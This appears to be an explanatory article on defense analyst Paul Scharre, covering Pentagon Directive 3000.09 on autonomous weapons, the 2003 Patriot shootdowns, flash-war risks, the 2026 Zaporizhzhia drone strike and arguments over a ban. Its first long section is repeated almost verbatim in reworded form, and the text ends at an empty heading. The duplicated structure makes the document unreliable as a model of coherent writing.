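# Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security: career, books and views on military AI and risk

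## Army, Pentagon and CNAS: Scharre's career and the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons

Paul Scharre is an American defense analyst and former Army Ranger who writes about military uses of artificial intelligence. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and the author of *Army of None* (2018), on autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), on competition with China over AI. He previously worked at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the first US policy on weapons that can pick their own targets. The directive dates from November 2012, and in 2026 Congress and the Trump administration were still arguing over how to revise it.

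Scharre's views are influential in Washington largely because of his work drafting the 2012 directive. He has also testified before the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, and TIME named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023. When he comments on the directive, he is partly assessing his own work, so those comments call for some care.

### From the Rangers to CNAS

Scharre led a special operations reconnaissance team in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served multiple tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, where he had an encounter with a child that he later recounted in *Army of None*. From 2008 to 2013 he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff that writes policy for the department. According to his CNAS biography, he also led work there on policy for surveillance programs and directed-energy technologies, and helped draft the 2010 Quadrennial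 Defense Review and the 2012 Defense Strategic Guidance, both of which set priorities for the armed forces. His last government post was special assistant to the under secretary of defense for policy.

He joined CNAS in 2014 as a fellow, became a senior fellow, and took over its Technology and National Security Program in 2017. In April 2021 he became vice president and director of studies, in charge of the center's research agenda, publications and research staff (CNAS, 2021). He later became executive vice president. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Paul Scharre*, a biography written after *Four Battlegrounds*, still lists the older title, while CNAS's own page now lists only the new one.

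### Autonomous weapons and the "loop"

Since 2012, the Pentagon has defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. People often classify weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop supervises while the weapon attacks by itself, and can stop it. A human out of the loop cannot intervene in time.

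The Aegis combat system on US Navy ships, which tracks incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them, can operate with humans in, on or out of the loop. If a sailor has to approve every shot, the sailor is in the loop. When many missiles arrive at once, the crew can let the computer choose targets and fire while they watch, ready to stop it, which puts them on the loop. If the shots come too fast for anyone to catch a mistake, the humans are out of the loop, even if the manual calls that setting something else. Autonomy therefore depends on how a machine is operated as much as on the machine itself, and it doesn't require anything we would now call advanced AI.

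The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's terms to the loop terms. "Semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, have a human in the loop. They include "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch toward a target that a person chose. "Operator-supervised" weapons have a human on the loop, and the directive counts them as autonomous. By this definition, the Pentagon has had autonomous weapons in service for decades, and overlooking that causes a good deal of confusion about US policy.

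### What the directive requires

Then-Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter signed the directive on November 21, 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that its stated aim was to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not mean to hit. The directive lists causes of failure including human error, coding mistakes and enemy hacking of the supply chain. Much of the text reads like a safety standard. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who later oversaw the directive's revision, said in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that it was in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapons.

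The central requirement of the current public version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that designers make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The glossary does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains that the word is deliberately flexible and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. This lets one rule cover both a ship's defenses and a swarm of drones, but it also allows two officials to disagree completely about a weapon while both stay within policy.

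The directive's testing rules require developers to show in realistic trials that a weapon works as expected against an enemy that adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. Trained operators must have a display they can readily understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. Later software changes require more testing. These rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

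Some autonomous weapons need additional approval from senior officials, both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Before development, the reviewers check whether the design leaves room for human judgment, how it accounts for risks to things that are not targets, whether test plans exist, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they require demonstrated results, a completed legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

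The following need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons defending bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects ("materiel") and never at people;
- operator-supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

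In cases of "urgent military need" the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review altogether.

### One weapon through the rules

In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, his clause-by-clause notes on the revised directive, Scharre (2023) uses the example of an Aegis-type missile defense on a ship with no crew. The Navy couldn't classify the system as semi-autonomous because it has an automatic mode. But it targets missiles rather than people, so it would fall under the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels if an operator on another ship or ashore could watch it and stop it. The program office would record that finding and proceed with ordinary testing and legal review. Under the 2012 version, the plan would have gone to senior officials, because the exemption covered only weapons located alongside people, who could physically shut them down.

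Small changes to the plan give a different answer:

| Version of the plan | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote operator can stop it | No | Supervised, fires at objects, defends an uncrewed vessel |
| Nobody can intervene once the radio link is jammed, and it is meant to keep firing | Yes | No longer operator-supervised |
| It may also fire at people in small boats | Yes | The exemption covers objects only |
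| The ship goes out to hunt any enemy vessel of a certain class | Yes | This is attack, and choosing a class of ship does not count as choosing a target |

### Neither a ban nor a human-in-the-loop rule

A "yes" in that table means that three officials have to approve the weapon, not that it is forbidden. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, described the mistaken belief that the directive bans autonomous weapons as widespread both inside and outside the Defense Department.

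Directive 3000.09 also doesn't require a human in the loop, although an unnamed Defense Department official told NOTUS for its June 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Nobody approves each shot when an Aegis is in automatic mode, and using it to defend a crewed ship doesn't need senior approval. The Congressional Research Service interprets "human judgment" as people deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which they can do without controlling it by hand.

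Scharre reads the directive's clause on time and area as ruling out any weapon with no limits on where or how long it can fight. I think he's right, but the limits are whatever fits the commander's intentions, and a commander could intend a very large operation.

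## Army, Pentagon and CNAS: Scharre's career and the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons

Paul Scharre is an American defense analyst and former Army Ranger who writes about military uses of artificial intelligence. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and the author of *Army of None* (2018), on autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), on competition with China over AI. Earlier, while working at the Pentagon, he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the first US policy on weapons that can pick their own targets. The directive dates from November 2012, and in 2026 Washington was again arguing over how to revise it.

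His views are influential there largely because he helped draft the directive. He has also testified before the Armed Services Committees of both houses of Congress, and TIME put him on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. His comments on the directive need to be read with some care, because he is partly assessing his own work.

### From the Rangers to CNAS

Scharre led a special operations reconnaissance team in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served multiple tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, later drawing on that service for a story about a child in *Army of None*. From 2008 to 2013 he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff that writes policy for the whole department. According to his CNAS biography, he also led work there on policy for surveillance programs and directed-energy technologies, and helped draft the 2010 Quadrennial Defense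 Review and the 2012 Defense Strategic Guidance, both of which set priorities for the armed forces. His last government post was special assistant to the under secretary of defense for policy.

Scharre joined CNAS in 2014, rose from fellow to senior fellow, and became director of its Technology and National Security Program in 2017. In April 2021 he became vice president and director of studies, in charge of the center's research agenda, publications and research staff (CNAS, 2021). He later became executive vice president. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography, *Paul Scharre*, which postdates *Four Battlegrounds*, still lists him as vice president and director of studies, while CNAS's page now gives only the newer title.

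### Autonomous weapons and the "loop"

Since 2012, the Pentagon has defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. People often classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one can intervene in time.

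A warship's missile defense can work in any of these ways. The Aegis combat system on US Navy ships tracks incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them. If a sailor has to approve every shot, the sailor is in the loop. When many missiles arrive at once, the crew can let the computer choose targets and fire while they watch, ready to halt it, which puts them on the loop. If the computer fires too fast for anyone to catch a mistake, the humans are out of the loop, even if the manual calls that setting something else. So autonomy depends on how a machine is operated as well as on the machine itself, and it doesn't require advanced AI.

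The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's vocabulary to the loop terms. "Semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, have a human in the loop. They include "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch toward a target a person chose. "Operator-supervised" weapons have a human on the loop, and the directive counts them as autonomous. By that definition, the Pentagon has had autonomous weapons in service for decades. A good deal of confusion about US policy comes from missing this.

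### What the directive requires

Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on November 21, 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's stated aim was to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not mean to hit. Much of the text reads like a safety standard, and the causes of failure it lists range from human error and coding mistakes to enemy infiltration of the supply chain. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who later oversaw the directive's revision, said in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that it was in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapons.

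The central requirement in the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The glossary does not define "appropriate". According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the word is deliberately flexible, and the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. This lets one rule cover both a ship's defenses and a swarm of drones, but it also means that two officials can disagree completely about a weapon and both be within policy.

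The testing rules are more concrete and require developers to show in realistic trials that a weapon works as expected against an adapting enemy. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators need a display they can readily understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. Changes to the system require more testing. These rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

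Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Before development, the reviewers check whether the design leaves room for human judgment, how it accounts for risks to things that are not targets, whether test plans exist, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they want demonstrated results, a completed legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

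The following need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons defending bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only objects ("materiel") and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again targeting only objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

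In cases of "urgent military need" the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review altogether.

### One weapon through the rules

*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), a set of clause-by-clause notes on the revised directive, raises the case of an Aegis-type missile defense on a ship with no crew. The system has an automatic mode, so the Navy could not field it as semi-autonomous. But because it shoots at missiles, which are objects, it would fall under the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels if an operator on another ship or ashore could watch it and stop it. The program office would record that finding and carry on with ordinary testing and legal review. Under the 2012 version, the plan would have gone to the senior officials, because the exemption then covered only weapons located alongside people, who could physically shut them down.

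Small changes to the plan give a different answer:

| Version of the plan | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A remote operator can stop it | No | Supervised, targets objects, defends an uncrewed vessel |
| The Navy intends it to keep firing with no link to an operator | Yes | No longer operator-supervised |
| It may also target people in small boats | Yes | The exemption covers objects only |
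| The ship goes out to hunt any enemy vessel of a certain class | Yes | This is attack, and naming a class of ship does not count as selecting a target |

### Neither a ban nor a human-in-the-loop rule

A "yes" in that table means that the senior officials have to approve the weapon, and they may well do so. US policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, described the mistaken belief that the directive bans autonomous weapons as widespread both inside and outside the Defense Department.

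The directive also does not require a human in the loop. In June 2026 an unnamed Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's text does not support this. Nobody approves each shot when an Aegis is in automatic mode, and a crewed ship can use it against a missile salvo without senior review. The Congressional Research Service interprets "human judgment" as people deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not require anyone to control it by hand.

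However, Scharre takes the clause on time and area to rule out any weapon with no bounds on where or how long it can fight. This reading is fair, but the bounds only have to fit the commander's intentions, and a commander could intend a very large operation.

### What changed in January 2023

The Pentagon reissued the directive on January 25, 2023, keeping the phrase "appropriate levels" and the core definition of an autonomous weapon. Horowitz had said in a May 2022 interview that the directive's fundamental approach remained sound (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) said the revision was not a radical change and did not adequately address the ethical, legal and security risks.

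Scharre notes changes in both directions. The revised directive limits area as well as time, whereas the 2012 text limited only time. A weapon that has already passed review must go through it again if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. Scharre considers the most significant clarification to be the definition of "specific target group", which an operator must select for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Without that definition, a program office could have classified a weapon that roams in search of one model of tank as semi-autonomous and skipped the review.

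Other edits loosened the rules. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon would behave as intended and now has to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. A new definition of failure makes clear that developers need only reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The exemption for defending crewed vessels covers only sudden or massed attacks, but the one for uncrewed vessels has no such limit. Any one of the senior officials can now request a waiver, whereas the old wording had them request it jointly.

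Many of the remaining changes are procedural and address flaws in the original. Scharre writes that the 2012 text didn't make clear how to start a review or even where to ask whether a weapon needed one. The new version created a working group to answer such questions and added a box to check in the acquisition process. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and Horowitz confirmed before the 2023 update that this was still true. In August 2023 a defense official said that the process had started but that the details were classified. The review that Scharre's group designed therefore went at least most of a decade without a case, and outsiders have little basis for judging whether it would stop a bad weapon.

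### Where the directive stands in December 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, a directive to speed up the use of AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09, with yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline has since passed, so the 2023 rules may no longer be in force.

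Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the haste. He wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trick hastily fielded systems into causing them, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. He saw a better opportunity in Congress, which could write the human role into law. The Just Security article describes a narrower problem that revising the policy could fix, which is that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous.

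Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, tell Congress about waivers, and report every year through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The Senate's draft of the next defense bill would go further and forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", again without defining them. The bill followed a dispute in which the Pentagon punished the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on the use of its models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

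The directive ties weapons that use AI to the Pentagon's AI ethics principles. Eisner (2026) reported in October, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, that a congressional watchdog had found AI weapons and projects that did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The Pentagon's work on AI weapons and projects is about to grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans to put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with initial operations by October 2027.

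### CNAS and its donors

Scharre has followed all of this since 2014 from CNAS, a nonprofit that Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded in 2007. It publishes research on defense and foreign policy, and people often move between it and government. Flournoy was under secretary of defense for policy from 2009 to 2012, while Scharre was on the Pentagon's civilian staff. She chaired the CNAS board when the center promoted him in 2021.

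CNAS publishes a list of its supporters, grouped by size of gift. Over the years, the list has included the weapons makers Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a foundation that also pays for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics think this money shapes its work. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argued in 2021 that CNAS had recommended policies that would benefit its donors.

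CNAS's stated policy is to keep sole editorial control over its research and take no institutional positions. This answers the charge that donors dictate conclusions, but it does less to limit their influence over the choice of subjects, since a donor who pays for a program on military AI has already influenced what its staff will work on. In Scharre's case the donors' interests differ. Arms makers gain when the Pentagon buys autonomous systems quickly, while a foundation worried about AI catastrophe would generally want more caution.

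## Army of None: accidents, speed and the argument over a ban, from 2014

When Scharre joined CNAS in 2014, the debate over autonomous weapons was mostly about whether they could be legal or ethical. Scharre thought it neglected safety. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he assumed that an autonomous weapon could be used lawfully in at least some settings and examined what happens when it fails. He argued that it might fail less often than a person and still be more dangerous, because it can do more damage before anyone stops it.

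### Damage before anyone can stop it

Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, so the crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dive on any enemy radar it finds.

Suppose both carry the same faulty software, which mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM can hit a friendly radar only if one is in its narrow field of view during those few minutes, and after one bad shot the crew can stop firing. The Harpy has hours to find a wrong target, and the crew may have no way to recall any already in the air. Still, each Harpy can destroy only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles and no radio link could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

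Scharre calls the harm a system can do between when it starts to fail and when a person corrects it its "damage potential". Militaries also have to add up this harm across a fleet, because identical weapons run identical software, and a flaw or hack that affects one probably affects them all. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one. This argument holds even if the machine is more accurate than a soldier on average.

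Scharre doubts that testing can remove all the flaws from the software, and he relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before anyone can react. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaky seal, a closed valve, a second valve that stuck open and two useless indicator lights combined within 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

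Such surprises can easily occur in modern weapons. Scharre cites error rates of 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand lines for some of the most rigorously tested code. At those rates, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. On the F-22's first Pacific deployment, the computers on eight jets shut down as they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had not revealed. Unlike reactors, weapons also face enemies who are looking for their flaws.

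### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre's main military case is the Patriot, an American air defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On March 24 a Patriot battery tracked a British Tornado jet, and its software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The equipment that aircraft carry to identify themselves to friendly radars should have revealed the mistake, but it failed, as it had in many training exercises. The Patriot was in semi-autonomous mode, so it needed a person's approval to fire. The operator accepted the computer's label and approved the shot, which killed the crew.

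The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On April 2 a battery showed a false ballistic missile track, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator did not know the track was false and switched the battery from standby to ready. Because the battery was in auto-fire mode, this made it fire at the false track, which the operator either did not know would happen or had forgotten. The interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why it hit that plane.

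In the first case the human in the loop added nothing, because he or she relied on the machine's answer. Army investigators criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question". Researchers call this automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. In the second case nobody knowingly decided to shoot. Scharre writes that humans were in the loop both times, but by his own definitions the second battery had a human on the loop at most.

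Two of the 11 Patriot engagements involved friendly aircraft, an 18 percent rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. The rate was tiny relative to the opportunities for error, since the Army had 60 Patriot batteries in the field and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Both measures are fair, and they show why rare failures still matter in a large war.

In Scharre's account, people noticed that something was wrong, stopped, and regained control. He argues that a Patriot nobody could switch off would probably have repeated the Tornado mistake, which is plausible because batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. But the record is less reassuring than he makes it sound. The day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed its radar. The second shootdown came about a week later.

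### What the human is for

Scharre distinguishes between three jobs that people do in an attack: guiding the weapon, judging whether the target is worth the harm, and acting as a last check against error. The weapons officer of an American F-15E did all three during the 1999 Kosovo war. The crew was steering a bomb toward a suspected Serbian radar when the bomb's camera showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer turned the bomb into an empty field. Scharre is happy for machines to take over the guiding but wants people to keep the other two jobs.

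His model is the C-RAM, which defends US bases against rockets and mortars. The computer tracks incoming rounds, aims, and prevents firing near friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms each target. He also pointed to chess, where he reported that teams of people and computers beat computers alone. That advantage has since disappeared. Scharre had conceded in a footnote that people already added nothing in fast games, which he likened to a mass missile attack, and that slower games would probably go the same way. Humans may therefore have no useful role in the kind of combat where militaries most want autonomy.

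Others thought the danger was overstated. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study by the defense research organization CNA, concluded that the usual worries either didn't match the technology or ignored that militaries use weapons as one part of a larger process. It rated the risk of civilian deaths and friendly fire from these causes as low. But the Patriot was also part of such a process, and the military had seen the identification fault in repeated exercises without fixing it.

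### A child on a hillside

Scharre brought the accident argument to a wider public in 2018 with *Army of None*. The book first surveys military robots and examines what counts as an autonomous weapon, then describes what the Pentagon, other countries and hobbyists are building. A part called "Runaway Gun" covers failure, and later parts cover speed, law and morality, and arms control.

In the introduction, Scharre describes being with a sniper team in Afghanistan, near the Pakistani border, when a girl of about five or six came toward them with some goats. She walked slowly around them, and the soldiers later realized that she had a radio and was reporting their position. Fighters arrived soon afterward. A person who scouts for the enemy is taking part in the fighting, and the laws of war set no minimum age, so by Scharre's reading the soldiers could lawfully have shot her. When the team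 discussed what to do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting the child.

A machine that strictly followed the laws of war might have fired. Programmers could add a rule that spares children, and commanders often set rules stricter than the law, but someone would have had to think of the case first. The roboticist Ronald Arkin draws the opposite lesson from human behavior in war and argues that robots could reduce civilian casualties. Scharre accepts that soldiers sometimes commit atrocities and takes seriously the possibility that automation will make war more precise, but he objects to removing the person altogether.

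The book brought the subject to readers well outside the defense world. Bill Gates named it one of his favorite books of 2018, and it won the Colby Award, a prize for writing on military affairs.

### Flash crash and flash war

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. US regulators traced the crash to an automated program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and to high-speed trading programs that reacted to it. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and researchers have pointed to other causes. Most accounts agree that the algorithms at least made the crash worse.

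A flash war would be the military version, with opposing automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. Rivals do not share their algorithms, so neither side can test in advance how their systems will interact. Both also have reason to speed up their decisions. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made worse but faster decisions. Scharre said he did not know how anyone could put a speed limit on war.

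Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they tripped more than 1,000 times. They work because every trader answers to the same regulators. Countries at war have no such authority over them, and a side that paused alone would invite attack. Scharre therefore wants each military to build its own human circuit breakers, people who can halt its systems. This would help with a malfunction but would do much less about the competition in speed, since the slower side would still be at a disadvantage.

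The analogy is also weaker for missiles and tanks than for markets. Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours that, cyberattacks aside, objects take time to move, so an exchange of missile salvos would probably last hours and a ground invasion at least days. The more realistic danger is at the start of a crisis. Officers given a vague order to defend themselves can follow it without starting a war, but a fully autonomous drone on patrol might start hostilities nobody chose by attacking a legitimate target that its commanders wanted left alone.

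### Scharre's forecast and the war in Ukraine

Some Chinese scholars use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat outpaces human control. In the same interview, Scharre gave a rough timetable for reaching it. He spoke of the Biden administration as over, so the timetable runs from 2025 at the earliest.

| Years ahead | Scharre's forecast | What reporters had described by late 2026 |
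| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 10 | Isolated use of autonomous weapons, not in large numbers | Russian and Ukrainian trials, and three deaths in Zaporizhzhia |
| 15 to 20 | Small swarms for scouting or for strikes that people approve; wider use of autonomous weapons | Small Ukrainian drone swarms in combat |
| 30 to 40 | Large-scale combat too fast for people to manage the tactics | Nothing close |

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the New York Times investigation. The drones flew in a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas, and sent no radio signals. Investigators found that they carried Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer in the drone that killed the three people was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine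 its stored terrain images and target-recognition code. They believe that an operator sent the drone to the gas station and it picked its final target there by itself. According to The Insider, it was looking for propane tanks, failed to get around a building, and exploded nearby.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence is good but comes from one side of the war. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three Ukrainians does not appear in their article.

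Whether the drone was autonomous in the Pentagon's sense is also debatable, since the propane tanks at one gas station look rather like the "specific target group" of a semi-autonomous weapon. But the drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off, and that matters more to Scharre's argument about accidents than how the drone is classified.

Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is running its own tests in Russian-held Crimea, with no reported deaths. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that one test gave drones full authority to find and kill. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim and officially bars AI from the final stage of an attack.

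Scharre's first prediction has come true early, and the second is starting to. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to* (2025) reported swarms that coordinated their own attacks in September 2025, possibly before he gave the interview. A team of three drones is far from routine use across an army, but his middle estimate now looks too slow. Scharre said the pace would depend on what works on the battlefield, and in Ukraine the enemy cannot jam a drone that needs no radio link. His last date is harder to judge. Before these trials, both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target an operator had already chosen.

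### The case for a ban

Campaigners want a treaty before such weapons become common. They argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, and that letting it choose whom to kill violates human dignity. They also fear that cheap autonomous weapons will spread to militias and terrorists.

In his influential paper *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. The programmers may have warned about the weapon's limits, the commander could not predict its choice, and punishing a machine is meaningless. If nobody can fairly be held responsible, Sparrow argues, it is wrong to use the weapon. Scharre argues in his 2016 report that whoever launches an autonomous weapon remains responsible for using it lawfully. This establishes who could be tried, but it doesn't fully answer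 Sparrow's concern about whether blaming that person would be fair.

The International Committee of the Red Cross took a narrower position in 2021, calling for binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit targets, area and duration, and require human supervision.

The argument reached a popular audience in November 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to hunt people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released it as diplomats met in Geneva. Scharre told the delegates there that the technology was changing constantly, which made the consequences hard to judge (*Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental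 Experts*, 2017).

He criticized the film the following month in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. He wrote that its plot required governments to mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, defenses to fail, and terrorists to obtain the drones and launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in early 2018 that the danger was that a few people could launch a great many such weapons at once, and that a treaty could prevent mass production.

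The war in Ukraine has supported parts of both sides' arguments. Both armies now use small drones in enormous numbers, so mass production looks much more plausible than it did in 2017. As Scharre expected, defenses have also appeared, including netting over the front of a nursery in the Russian city of Belgorod. Nobody has yet used autonomous drones for the kind of massacre shown in the film.

### Scharre's alternatives

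In *Army of None*, Scharre argues that bans tend to succeed when a weapon seems horrible, offers little military advantage, and only a few countries need to cooperate. Autonomous weapons do badly on the last two criteria. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a ban, since the same drone can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its software. He therefore thinks a full ban is unrealistic and suggests that countries explore a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Militaries need these less than they need autonomous weapons that hit ships or missiles. Soldiers can also escape a weapon that targets tanks by abandoning the tank, but they have no similar way to escape one that targets people.

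This overlaps with the Red Cross's position and is probably the most promising ground for agreement. But by the Ukrainian account, the software on the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was looking for propane tanks, so a rule against targeting people would not have covered it. The Red Cross's separate limits on where and how such weapons may attack objects would be more relevant.

In his other proposals, Scharre assumes that the weapons will exist. In 2021 he and Michael Horowitz suggested an "autonomous incidents" agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea accord, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships and aircraft would avoid dangerous maneuvers and simulated attacks. A modern version could set rules for how autonomous ships and drones behave near a rival's forces. The two also want countries to share norms for testing, since every side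 loses if a badly tested weapon starts a fight. These measures appeal mainly because they would require governments to give up very little.

Any of these rules needs a definition of "autonomous weapon", and that need has slowed diplomats down for years. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, separately considers munitions, platforms, and systems for planning whole operations because the term is so broad. A definition broad enough to cover the Zaporizhzhia drone could also cover missile defenses that navies have relied on for decades.

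### The UN talks of 2026

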